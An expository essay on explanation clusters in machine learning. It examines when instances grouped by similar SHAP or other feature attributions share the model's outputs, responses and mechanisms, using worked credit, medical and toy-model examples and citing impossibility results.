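# Whether a model treats the instances in one explanation cluster alike

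## Explanation clusters and what "treated alike" can mean

A machine-learning model turns the recorded facts about a case, such as a person's income, into a prediction. These facts are called features. With most modern models, nobody can find the reasons for a prediction by inspecting the model itself, and attribution methods are one response to this problem. An attribution is a list of numbers for a single prediction, one per feature, each measuring how much that feature contributed. An explanation cluster is a group of instances that an analyst has put together because their attributions are similar, regardless of how similar their raw data are. Analysts build these clusters to summarize a model's behavior across thousands of cases, and they usually conclude that the model treats every member of a cluster alike. That conclusion is sometimes correct, but it depends a good deal on what "alike"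 means.

Suppose a lender rates applicants' income and savings from 0 to 10, uses the lower rating as their score, and approves anyone who scores 2 or more. Ana has income 1 and savings 3. Ben has income 3 and savings 1. Both score 1, so the lender refuses them. Their data are different, but the most popular attribution method attributes half a point of each score to income and half to savings, so clustering the attributions will put Ana and Ben in the same group. If each then gets a raise worth one point of income, Ana's score rises to 2 and she gets the loan, but Ben's score stays at 1 and he is still refused.

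### How an attribution comes about

A trained model is a function, *f*, that takes the features of an instance and returns a number. Training adjusts the model's internal settings until its outputs fit past examples. The lender's rule is simple enough to write down, but a real credit model might use XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. For yes-or-no questions, the output is often the log-odds of "yes" (the logarithm of the odds), and the attributions are then in log-odds too.

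The claim that income contributed half a point depends on a comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace this to the way people assign blame, which is to imagine the cause absent and compare. A model can't run on an absent feature, so the analyst picks reference inputs, called the background data or baseline, to stand in for absence. For a picture, the baseline might be an all-black image. For Ana and Ben, the baseline is an applicant with 0 on both features, who scores 0.

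The half-and-half split comes from Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among its players. SHAP, the usual name for the machine-learning version, treats the features as the players. The idea is to reveal the instance's features one at a time, note how far the output moves when each one arrives, and average over all the orders in which they could arrive. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, write the value for feature *i* as

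$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(S\cup\{i\})-f_x(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *M* features, *S* is a set of features added before feature *i*, and $f_x(S)$ is the model's output when the values of the features in *S* come from the instance and the rest come from the background data. The fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

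Two features can be added in two orders, and each order gets a weight of ½. For Ana, the output is 0 with neither feature, 0 with income alone (the lower of 1 and 0), 0 with savings alone (the lower of 0 and 3) and 1 with both. So income gets ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½, and savings gets the same. The calculation gives the same values for Ben. Neither feature changes the output until the other is present, so the formula splits the one point evenly between them.

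When the background contains many instances, $f_x(S)$ is an average. Lundberg and colleagues illustrate this with a small tree for disease risk, in which the average risk is 20 and a patient with both fever and cough has a risk of 80. The Shapley values split the 60-point difference equally between the two symptoms. When they showed the tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the points as they saw fit, the equal split was the most common answer. That split is natural because fever and cough play the same part for that patient. Ana's two features play different parts, since income is what holds her score down, but she still gets an equal split.

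Shapley values have a property called completeness, which means that an instance's attributions add up to its output minus the average output on the background data. Ana's two attributions of 1/2 add up to 1, which is her score of 1 minus the baseline's 0. Completeness fixes this total but doesn't constrain how it is divided among the features.

Credit can also be divided using the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the instance itself. Multiplying each slope by the feature's value gives a quick attribution, but it fails where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a function of one feature that climbs from 0 to 1 and then levels off. Past that point the slope is zero, so the feature gets no credit even though it is the only one. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the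 instance, which restores completeness. The lender's rule and Ana's numbers are their example. Integrated gradients credits all of Ana's point to income and, by symmetry, all of Ben's to savings, so it separates a pair that Shapley values group together. Although they proposed integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

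Work on images often uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). The method starts from a neural network's output and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each neuron's portion among the neurons that feed it. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

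### From attributions to clusters

Clustering requires a measure of distance between instances. The simplest is the straight-line distance between their lists of attributions, which is 0 for Ana and Ben, although their raw data are about 2.8 apart. In *SHAP and LIME*, Gramegna and Giudici (2021) clustered attributions from a model of default among Italian companies, using a standardised version of this distance that rescales each feature's attributions by their spread.

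Given a distance, k-means places a chosen number of centres, assigns each instance to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its members and repeats. Density-based methods such as HDBSCAN find dense regions separated by sparse ones, and can leave isolated instances out of every cluster. Spectral clustering links nearby instances into a network and cuts it where the links are weakest. The *Clustering* page in the manual for scikit-learn, a standard Python library, lists k-means as suited to flat geometry and clusters of even size. Gramegna and Giudici ran spectral clustering alongside k-means because they did not want to be limited to the convex groups that k-means produces.

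### The premise and its origin

*SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2025) describes a now-common method, which is to train an XGBoost model, compute Shapley values, plot them in two dimensions, cluster them with HDBSCAN, and then return to the raw data to find what the members of each cluster have in common. The premise is that members of a cluster get similar predictions "for similar reasons". *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026) repeats this premise almost word for word and adds that the Shapley values "encode the model's decision-making process". Lin and Fukuyama work with medical applications, but clustering Shapley values is also used in other fields. *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (2026) applies k-means to the Shapley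 values of census tracts to group the tracts "by why they are predicted to have gaps" in internet adoption. The three resulting groups still largely follow how rural a tract is.

The idea goes back to Lundberg and colleagues, who named it "supervised clustering" in 2018. They wanted to solve a practical problem with ordinary clustering, which compares features in different units, so someone must decide how many dollars count as much as one year of age. Attributions remove this problem because they are all in the units of the model's output. A feature that the model ignores also drops out, since its attribution is zero however much the feature varies.

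Their demonstration used census records. An XGBoost model of 500 trees predicted the log-odds that a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and they clustered the attributions for 2,000 people. The figure caption describes groups that share "similar reasons for making money". This wording is a slip, because the attributions explain the model's predictions rather than people's incomes.

The clusters were checked by replacing each person's output with their group's average and measuring how much of the variation in outputs remained as the clustering went from 2,000 groups of one to a single group. Clusters of Shapley values kept more of the variation than clusters of Saabas values, an older attribution for trees that reveals the features in only one order. Members of the same group therefore had similar outputs. This is expected from completeness, because two instances with the same attributions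 against the same background must have the same output. The check is a fair way to compare two attribution methods, but it does not test the claim about reasons.

In the same paper, Lundberg and colleagues also ran a more probing test, on a model that scored the sentiment of airline tweets. They took the most negative feature of each test tweet, swapped in that feature's value from another random tweet, and ran the model again to see how far the score rose. They used this to compare attribution methods one tweet at a time, not to find out whether the members of a cluster react alike.

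### Four senses of "treated alike"

The weakest sense of "treated alike" is same output, which means the model returns nearly the same number for both instances. The census check tests this by comparing predictions within the cluster, and Ana and Ben pass.

The next meaning is same attributions, where every feature made nearly the same contribution to both predictions, under one attribution method and one set of background data. This can be tested by measuring the spread of attributions inside the cluster. In *CohEx*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the average squared distance between each member's attributions and the cluster's mean. Another measure is the silhouette score, which compares how close an instance is to its own cluster with how close it is to the nearest other one. Gramegna and Giudici report a silhouette of 0.370 for clusters of Shapley values against 0.143 for clusters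 of LIME weights (LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model in its neighbourhood), and conclude that Shapley values discriminate better between groups. But clustering algorithms are designed to make clusters tight, so a good score means that the algorithm succeeded in grouping the numbers it received. Ana and Ben, at distance zero, would get the best possible score.

Two instances have the same response if the same change to a feature would move the model's output by about the same amount in both cases, for every change on a stated list. The list matters because two instances can respond alike to small changes but differently to large ones. We can test for the same response by making the changes and rerunning the model. For example, one point of extra income adds 1 to Ana's score and 0 to Ben's, so they don't have the same response.

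One can also trace how an applicant's score changes across a feature's whole range. If Ana's savings stay at 3 while her income rises from 0 to 10, her score climbs until income reaches 3 and then levels off. Ben's levels off when income reaches 1. Statisticians call each of these lines an individual conditional expectation curve, and the average of the lines over all instances a partial dependence plot. The average here climbs steeply, then at half the rate, then flattens at a score of 2, which describes neither applicant. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) clusters instances by the shape of these curves, without using attributions. This is a more direct way to study how the model responds to changes in a feature. However, Britton points out that varying one feature while holding the others fixed produces cases that never occur, such as small children six feet tall, and the model's output for them may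 be outlandish.

"Treated alike" can also mean same mechanism, where the model gets from input to output by the same internal computation. Suppose the lender's program returns income if income is below savings, and otherwise returns savings. Ana and Ben then go down different branches. A second program could add the two features, subtract the absolute difference between them and halve the result. It would give every possible applicant the same score as the first program, but it has no branches, so Ana and Ben would go through the same arithmetic. Shapley values are identical for the two programs because the formula uses only inputs and outputs.

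Sundararajan and colleagues require attributions to satisfy implementation invariance, which means that two networks that compute the same function must get the same attributions. They argue that training can settle on either of two sets of internal settings by chance, and that an explanation should not depend on which one it reaches. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain the function, but an attribution that meets the requirement cannot, by itself, be evidence about mechanism. Layer-wise relevance propagation does produce scores that depend on the network's internals, which they count as a fault, but that dependence is not enough to explain what the internals do.

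Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, reach a similar conclusion about a related practice, clustering a network's inputs or internal activations. They accept that such a clustering is a testable explanation, since one can check how well the clusters predict the network's behaviour, but object that it gives no step-by-step causal chain from input to output. Testing for a shared mechanism requires intervening inside the model, for instance by disabling the same component for both instances and comparing the effects. Researchers who look for circuits in language models do roughly this.

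Lin and Fukuyama found in 2026 that the Shapley values of a single decision tree fall into clusters that match its leaves, the end points at which it issues a prediction. Instances in one leaf have the same results on the same series of yes-or-no tests, so each cluster corresponds to a shared path through the tree. A neural network has no such list of paths to compare its clusters with. In the same experiments, the neural network's clusters were the most distinct of the three models on simulated data, but less distinct than XGBoost's on handwritten digits and patient records.

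### Which sense each use needs

People build explanation clusters for several purposes with different requirements: to summarise a model, find its bugs, discover subgroups in a population, and give reasons or advice to the members of a group.

If a summary of a cluster says only which features contributed to the predictions, the instances need only have the same attributions. Meng and colleagues describe a "cohort explanation" as a middle way between explaining the whole model at once, which is too coarse, and explaining every prediction separately, which is too much to read. In their toy medical example, a model predicts illness from age and family history, and the patients fall into three groups, according to whether both features matter, only age does, or neither. Britton has the same purpose, but in his example warm weather increases the use of a bike-sharing scheme on weekends and plays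 less of a role on weekdays. Most readers will take that to mean that a warmer Saturday would raise the forecast by more than a warmer Tuesday. That is a claim about how the forecast responds to a change in temperature, which similar attributions don't justify.

Clusters of instances with the same attributions are enough to start looking for a bug, since a cluster only has to direct someone's attention. Britton observes that no data scientist would debug a model by reading the explanations of ten random cases out of 100,000. Confirming the bug requires a test of response. For example, if a cluster of heatmaps suggests that an image classifier recognises horses by a copyright tag, somebody has to remove the tag and see whether the score falls. Repairing the bug by editing the network's internals, rather than retraining it on better data, requires that the instances share the same mechanism.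 Otherwise the edit will fix some members of the cluster and miss others.

When explanation clusters are used to find subgroups, the claim is about the world, and the model is an instrument. In *Clusters in Explanation Space*, Schulz, Verma and colleagues (2019) train a classifier to separate the sick from the healthy and then cluster its attributions, hoping to find "different reasons for belonging to the same class" and, through them, subtypes of a disease. They credit the 2018 paper with the idea. Having the same attributions is enough to form such groups, but showing that they are real subtypes takes outside evidence. Schulz and colleagues supplied some by taking data with known subclasses, merging these into two broad classes, training the classifier on the broad classes only, and checking whether the clusters recovered the original subclasses.

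Two refused applicants can share their reasons only relative to a stated reference group. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses Shapley values to pick the leading reason for an applicant's low score, by comparison with applicants who narrowly passed. The attributions add up exactly to the gap in score, but the Shapley rule does not determine whether the comparison group should be all applicants who narrowly passed or only those who resemble the applicant in the characteristics the model uses. Once the reference is stated, having the same attributions is enough for two applicants to share their reasons, provided the reference suits the question. Ana's and Ben's equal halves came from a comparison with an applicant who has nothing, so the halves add up to their score of 1 and don't explain a refusal. If they are instead compared with an applicant who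 just passes, with 2 on both features, Shapley values attribute all of Ana's one-point shortfall to income and all of Ben's to savings, so they no longer share a reason.

Giving people in a cluster the same advice requires more than giving them the same reason. They must also have the same response to the recommended change, and Ana and Ben need opposite letters. Similar attributions are most tempting to rely on for advice, and least sufficient for it. Lin and Fukuyama come close to this use in their study of Alzheimer's patients. Two of their clusters both consist of people with the disease. In one, the average attribution towards that diagnosis is 0.84 for a short test of memory and language and 0.58 for a clinical interview rating. In the other, the figures are 0.31 and 0.97. Lin and Fukuyama suggest that treatments aimed at the abilities the short test measures might work better in the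 first cluster, and treatments aimed at the domains of the interview rating might work better in the second.

They offer this as a hypothesis, and it follows from the attributions only if two more things are true. First, the model's output would have to respond most to the feature with the larger attribution, which they did not test. Second, the disease would have to respond as the model does, which only a trial of the treatments could show. Both features measure symptoms, so a better score on one of them could lower the predicted risk without making the patient any less ill.

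### False merges and false splits

A clustering can contain false merges, where one cluster holds instances the model treats differently, and false splits, where two or more clusters hold instances the model treats alike. Both terms depend on what "alike" means. Putting Ana and Ben in one Shapley cluster is a false merge if "alike" refers to response, but a correct merge if it refers to output or attributions.

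A false split can occur if the lender instead scores applicants by adding income and savings. Ana and Ben both score 4. Her attributions are 1 for income and 3 for savings, and his are the reverse, so a clustering with enough groups will separate them. But an extra point of either feature adds exactly one point to either applicant's score. Under this rule, every applicant's score changes in the same way when a feature changes, so any division into clusters is a false split as far as response goes.

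Lin and Fukuyama's results on handwritten digits show something like both errors. Their convolutional network, a type that detects strokes wherever they appear in an image, classified 98 per cent of the test images correctly, better than their decision tree or their XGBoost model. But when they plotted its attributions in two dimensions, only the digits 5, 7, 8 and 9 formed clusters of their own, and the other six ran together. They think this happened because the same stroke covers different pixels in different images, so the attributions for two images of one digit don't line up. If that is right, images that the network recognises by the same stroke can land far apart, which is a false split by mechanism. Treating the other six digits as one cluster would be a false merge by even the easiest standard, since the network gives those digits different outputs.

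Which error is worse depends on how the clusters are used. In a summary, a false split gives the reader an extra paragraph to read. In a search for bugs, a false split adds some inspection time, but a false merge can hide twenty faulty predictions among two thousand sound ones. A lender who writes to refused applicants cluster by cluster should accept many false splits, which mean sending the same letter under two headings, to avoid a false merge that would send Ben a letter telling him to find a better-paid job.

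## When equal attributions guarantee equal responses, and when they do not

The only guarantee that comes with every cluster of complete attributions concerns outputs. Write $\phi_j(x)$ for the attribution of feature *j* at instance *x*, and let *x′* be a second instance. Completeness measures both sets of attributions from the same average output, so subtracting one total from the other removes that average and leaves

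$$|f(x)-f(x')|=\Bigl|\sum_j\bigl(\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x')\bigr)\Bigr|\le\sum_j\bigl|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x')\bigr|$$

Therefore, if two applicants' attributions differ by at most 0.05 on each of ten features, the model's outputs for them differ by at most 0.5. If the outputs are log-odds, the probabilities differ by at most 0.125, because the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities has a maximum slope of ¼.

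The right-hand side adds up absolute differences, whereas most clusterings use straight-line distance. With *d* features, the sum can be as large as √*d* times the straight-line distance. If two instances are a straight-line distance of 0.2 apart, their outputs can differ by at most 0.4 with four features, but by as much as 2 with a hundred. When there are many features, instances that are close together in a cluster can therefore have quite different predictions. An analyst who has rescaled the attributions, as Gramegna and Giudici did, has to convert them back into units of output before using the bound.

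The bound doesn't apply to scores that lack completeness. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a way to score the internal parts of a language model by learning which to keep when only a limited number may stay. The method only compares the scores with each other, so adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change anything it computes, and their sum carries no information about the output.

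Even with complete attributions, the bound limits only the gap between the model's current outputs for the two instances. It does not limit the difference between their responses, because a response depends on what the model would output after a change, at points different from both instances. An analyst needs to know something about the model to draw conclusions about those points.

### Additive models

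It helps most to know that the model is additive, which means that its output is a constant plus a separate function of each feature:

$$f(x)=c+\sum_j g_j(x_j)$$

Logistic regression has this form when the output is log-odds, and so does a boosted ensemble in which every tree splits only once. The functions $g_j$ can have any shape, but no feature changes the effect of another.

Shapley values require hiding features, and there are two common ways to fill in the hidden values. The interventional version takes them from the background data without regard to what is already revealed, so a four-year-old might get an adult's height. The observational version takes them only from cases that match the revealed features. Under the interventional version, revealing feature *j* in an additive model replaces the average of $g_j$ with $g_j(x_j)$ and leaves every other term alone. This happens wherever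 *j* comes in the order, so the average over orders is simply

$$\phi_j(x)=g_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[g_j(X_j)\bigr]$$

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that this holds however strongly the features depend on one another. The observational version requires independent features. They also trained an additive model on a travel dataset and estimated its Shapley values with the default settings of a standard package. The estimates for the feature they plotted fell almost exactly on the model's curve.

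Equal attributions on feature *j* now mean that $g_j$ has the same value at both instances. Whether the instances respond alike depends on how the feature is changed. If the change sets the feature to a fixed value *b*, as blanking a pixel does, the output moves by $g_j(b)-g_j(x_j)$, which is the same for both. If it shifts the feature by an amount *a*, as in advice to earn another hundred dollars a month, the output moves by $g_j(x_j+a)-g_j(x_j)$. This can differ between the instances, because they may have different feature values at which $g_j$ is equal.

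Equal attributions guarantee equal responses if every $g_j$ is strictly monotone, which means that it always rises or always falls. Such a function never takes the same value twice, so two instances with the same attribution for every feature must also have the same inputs to the model. They therefore share their output, attributions, response and mechanism, and the premise behind explanation clusters holds in all four senses.

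The guarantee always holds but is of little use, because a cluster of exactly equal attributions in such a model contains only duplicates. In a linear model, where $\phi_j$ is a weight times the feature's distance from its mean, clustering the attributions amounts to clustering the raw data after multiplying each feature by its weight. Every boundary between clusters is then a false split by response, as with the lender's rule that adds income and savings.

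Attributions in real clusters are only nearly equal, and strict monotonicity is not enough for those. The function $g(x)=1-e^{-x}$ always rises but flattens out, so its values at 5 and 8 differ by less than 0.007, and almost any clustering would join the two instances. Yet if both features fall by 4, one output drops by 0.36 and the other by 0.02. Avoiding this requires a minimum slope. If the slope of $g_j$ is at least *m* in absolute value everywhere, then attributions within ε of each other imply feature values within ε/*m*. Boosted trees have no such minimum because their functions are step functions. Two people on the same step get the same attribution even if one is a dollar short of the next step and the other is a thousand dollars short.

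With tabular data, an analyst can sometimes use an additive model and lose little accuracy. Bordt and von Luxburg compared additive models with boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers on four datasets. The additive models did fairly well, although on the more complex datasets at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate.

This choice isn't available with language models. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, cannot represent an additive function of the words in its input, apart from trivial cases such as a constant. A transformer combines words using attention weights that sum to one, so it computes a weighted average. Averaging copies of one vector gives the same vector, so a text made up of one word repeated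 five times produces the same output as the word alone, whereas an additive model would add the word's score five times.

The proof leaves out the information about word positions that real transformers receive. Leemann and colleagues therefore trained unmodified versions of three older language models, BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, on artificial texts from a ten-word vocabulary, in which adding up fixed word scores gave the log-odds. The models' outputs stayed almost constant when the test texts repeated the word "perfect", while small fully connected networks learned the sum well. The researchers propose giving each word both a value and an importance. The value is the word's effect when it stands alone, and the importance is how much it counts among other words. A single attribution can't distinguish a word with a strong effect but little importance from a word with a weak effect but great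 importance. After deleting up to ten words from a text, they used the values and importances to predict the new output with up to 70 per cent less error than the next best method.

### Three false merges in numbers

Suppose a model has one feature and returns its square. With only one feature, every complete method must give the attribution $x^2$ minus the background average of $x^2$. If that average is 1, then *x* = 2 and *x* = −2 both get an attribution of 3. But the slopes at these points are 4 and −4, and adding 1 to the feature takes one output from 4 to 9 and the other from 4 to 1. Because the model is additive, setting *x* to a fixed value moves both outputs equally, but that is little use to someone who wants to know whether to raise or lower *x*. Many medical measurements are risky on both sides of a healthy range, so a cluster of patients whose "blood sugar raises the predicted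 risk" may include some whose sugar is too low.

The sign of a feature's attribution doesn't determine which way the feature should change to raise the output, either. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers the model $x_1-x_2^2$ and a person with $x_2=4$. If the background values of $x_2$ are spread evenly between 2 and 5, their average square is 13 and the attribution of $x_2$ is 13 − 16 = −3. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average square is 28 and the attribution is +12. In both cases the slope for $x_2$ is −8, so the person would raise the output by lowering $x_2$ a little.

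A product of two features causes a worse false merge. Suppose the model returns $x_1x_2$, and the features are independent and average zero in the background data. Revealing one feature leaves the expected output at zero, because the hidden feature averages zero. Revealing the other then changes it to $x_1x_2$. Each feature is revealed last in half of the orders, so each has an attribution of $x_1x_2/2$.

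| Instance | Output | Attributions | Gradient | Output after adding 1 to $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0.25) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 4) | 1.25 |
| (0.5, 2) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | 3 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (−1, −1) | 0 |

The attributions are exactly equal, so no clustering algorithm can separate these instances, however many clusters it makes. They also respond differently when the change sets $x_1$ to a fixed value. At $x_1=1$, the outputs are 0.25, 2 and −1. Another attribution method may not help. Integrated gradients separated Ana from Ben, but from a baseline of (0, 0) it also gives each feature $x_1x_2/2$. Multiplying each feature's gradient by its value gives (1, 1) for all three instances, although their gradients differ.

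Shapley values split all interactions evenly in this way. Any function of independent features can be written as a sum of terms for single features, pairs and larger groups, and *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) describes how SHAP divides each term equally among its features. A feature's attribution is therefore the sum of its shares, which can't be recovered from the attribution alone. As Bordt and von Luxburg point out, individual Shapley values can't show whether a model relies on separate effects or complex interactions.

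Analysts often expect a feature that changes the model's whole rule to stand out in the attributions. For example, a model might have three features, $x_1$, $x_2$ and a switch $g$, each either 0 or 1, with a baseline of 0 for all three. When $g$ is 0, the model returns 1 if at least one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1 (an OR). When $g$ is 1, it returns 1 only if both are 1 (an AND).

At (1, 1, *g* = 0), the switch is at its baseline value, so its attribution is 0. Whichever of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other changes nothing, so the attributions are (½, ½, 0). At (1, 1, *g* = 1), the switch lowers the output from 1 to 0 if it is added when exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is in place, which happens in two of the six orders. It changes nothing in the other four, so its attribution is −⅓. The attributions must sum to 1, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are interchangeable,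 so they get ⅔ each.

Both instances have an output of 1. Setting $x_1$ to 0 leaves the OR instance's output at 1 but changes the AND instance's output to 0. Their attributions are 0.41 apart, while those of any other two of the eight possible inputs are either identical or at least 0.71 apart. A method that builds clusters by repeatedly joining the nearest groups would therefore join these two instances before any other pair whose attributions differ.

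Attributions can't distinguish the inputs (0, 0, *g* = 0) and (0, 0, *g* = 1), because revealing any of their features leaves the output at 0 and so every attribution is zero. Yet setting $x_1$ to 1 raises the output to 1 under OR and leaves it at 0 under AND. A zero attribution therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same objection to SHAP, using a continuous regression model in which a feature's score is zero even though changing the feature can change the prediction.

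### What interaction values add

One remedy for attributions that fold interactions into single features is to report the interactions separately. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) proposed SHAP interaction values, which replace the list of attributions with a table. The diagonal holds each feature's main effect, and the other cells hold the interaction effects of pairs. Bordt and von Luxburg extend the idea to groups of any size *n* and prove that it recovers any model whose interactions involve at most *n* features, which extends the additive guarantee from single features to groups.

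Another version, which *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) introduced, is easy to work out by hand. Start with the joint effect of two features *i* and *j* when a set *T* of other features is already revealed:

$$\delta_{ij}(T)=f_x(T\cup\{i,j\})-f_x(T\cup\{i\})-f_x(T\cup\{j\})+f_x(T)$$

This is zero if the two features simply add their effects, negative if they can stand in for each other, and positive if they need each other. With *n* features in all, the value of the pair is a weighted sum, in the form that *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives:

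$$\phi_{ij}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1}\delta_{ij}(T)$$

At (1, 1, *g* = 0), the joint effect of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is −1 both before and after the switch is revealed. These two cases have weights ⅔ and ⅓, so the pair's value is −1. The two pairs that include the switch get 0. At (1, 1, *g* = 1), the joint effect is −1 before the switch is revealed and +1 afterwards, so the pair's value is −⅔ + ⅓ = −⅓. The two pairs that include the switch also get −⅓ each. The single-feature terms are 1, 1 and 0 at both instances. When clustering uses the full set of values, the instances are 0.82 apart, twice the distance between their ordinary attributions.

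Interaction values don't separate the other false merges. In the product model, the pair's value is 1 in every row of the table and both main effects are zero. The parabola has no feature pairs. The two all-zero inputs of the switch model stay together because all their joint effects are zero. An analyst can still use interaction values to tell when additive reasoning doesn't apply. An additive model that gave an instance attributions of (0.5, 0.5) would have main effects of 0.5 and 0.5 and a pair value of 0, rather than the 0, 0 and 1 found in the product model.

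Getting this warning requires computing many interactions. Thirty features make 435 pairs, and the number of groups grows quickly with their size. Interactions in larger groups are also hard to measure. Bordt and von Luxburg tested their estimates on checkerboard functions, whose output depends on a single interaction among a chosen number of features. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, given enough samples. They could detect a seven-way interaction but not measure it with any reasonable number of samples. With few samples, the estimates showed lower-order effects that didn't exist. A random forest they trained to predict income relied on very high-order interactions, which a table of pairs would miss.

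For clusters of interaction values, the bound on outputs depends on which version of the index the software computes. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that the original 1999 index dropped completeness and that later versions restored it in different ways. The bound requires completeness, so it doesn't hold for the original index.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that for a wide class of models, even a cleverer reading of ordinary attributions can't recover the response. They start with a yes-or-no question about a model's behaviour, such as whether its output rises when a certain feature of a certain instance increases slightly. A test is any rule that answers the question from the attributions for that instance. The test's sensitivity is how often it answers yes when the truth is yes, and its specificity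 is how often it answers no when the truth is no, each measured on the model where it does worst.

Someone who ignores the attributions and answers yes with probability *p* has a sensitivity of *p* and a specificity of 1 − *p*. The theorem is that no test can do better:

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A test with a sensitivity of 0.9 can thus have a specificity of at most 0.1.

The theorem requires the attribution method to be complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. The question must concern the model's behaviour in some region around the instance, and the background data must extend beyond that region. The class of possible models must also include models that behave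 one way inside the region and can behave in other ways outside it. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

The proof constructs two models with the same attributions but opposite responses to a small change in a feature. Suppose the only feature is income, the instance has an income of 5, and the background consists of two people with incomes of 0 and 10. Both models return 0 for the background people and 1 for the instance. Between incomes of 4 and 6, one model rises steadily from 0.9 to 1.1, and the other falls from 1.1 to 0.9. Outside that range, each bends back to 0. By completeness, both give income an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1. A test that receives only this number can't distinguish the models, so it must answer yes with the same probability for both. If that probability is *q*, the test's sensitivity is at most *q* and its specificity at most 1 − *q*. With more features, the same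 construction works on each function in an additive model, because linearity allows each feature's attribution to be computed separately.

This is possible because attributions depend on the model's behaviour far from the instance. *VARSHAP* (2025) demonstrates this with two invented patient datasets that had the same prediction rule near one patient but differed in a distant group of patients. SHAP's attributions for that patient varied significantly between the datasets. *VARSHAP* proposes an attribution method that depends more on local behaviour, and its values were more consistent.

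The theorem compares two models at one instance, whereas an explanation cluster groups instances from one model, so the theorem alone doesn't show that any cluster contains a false merge. The parabola, product and switch examples do show this, each within a single model. Adding a switch also turns the proof's two models into such an example. The combined model applies the rising function when the switch is 0 and the falling function when it is 1. The two functions agree at incomes of 0, 5 and 10, the only incomes the calculation uses, so changing the switch never changes the output there and the switch's attribution is zero. Two people with an income of 5 and different switch settings therefore both get attributions of (1, 0), even though a small raise moves their outputs in opposite directions.

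*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result for feature rankings. If two strongly correlated features have equal effects, then for any model that ranks one above the other, an equally accurate model ranks them in the opposite order. In simulations with equal effects, the order flipped about half the time. This result also compares different models, and it matters to someone who retrains a model and expects to find the same clusters.

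An attribution can also mislead without a specially built pair of models. If the data for the parabola are symmetric about zero, each instance has a counterpart with the same attribution and the opposite slope, so anyone who infers the slope's direction from the attribution's sign will be wrong half the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained neural networks, comparing the behavior inferred from the attributions with the networks' actual behavior. SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing. This result is more worrying for practice than the theorem, because nobody designed these networks to defeat an attribution method. However, the experiments tested single instances, so they don't measure how often members of a cluster respond differently.

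### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem's main limitation, which Bilodeau and colleagues themselves stress, is that it is a worst-case result over a rich class of models. A given network may not contain the bends that the proof relies on, and a well-behaved model's attributions may be a decent guide to its responses. But an analyst who has only the attributions can't tell whether the model is well behaved. The worst case can also be deliberate. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, note from earlier work that a dishonest provider can build a model whose attributions hide what it relies on.

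The theorem does not rule out using gradients to answer sufficiently local questions. Gradients are not complete, and the slope at a point determines which way the output moves for a small enough step. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, a step against a slope of size *s* lowers the output as long as the step is shorter than 2*s*/β. For the parabola at *x* = 2, the slope is 4 and β is 2, so any step to the left shorter than 4 lowers the output. A step of exactly 4 reaches −2, where the output is 4 again.

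Günther and colleagues show what happens without a limit on β. They call an explanation informative if learning it narrows the models that could have made the prediction to a class that is worse at fitting random labels. Gradients are informative for functions whose slopes are limited in size and change slowly, but not for nearly straight functions that may have tiny, steep ripples, because the slope at a point may belong to a ripple. If the slopes are limited in size, reporting how far around the instance the gradient stays stable makes it informative again. For clustering, this means that instances with similar gradients respond alike to steps that are small compared with the model's ripples, and the length of those steps has to be determined from the model.

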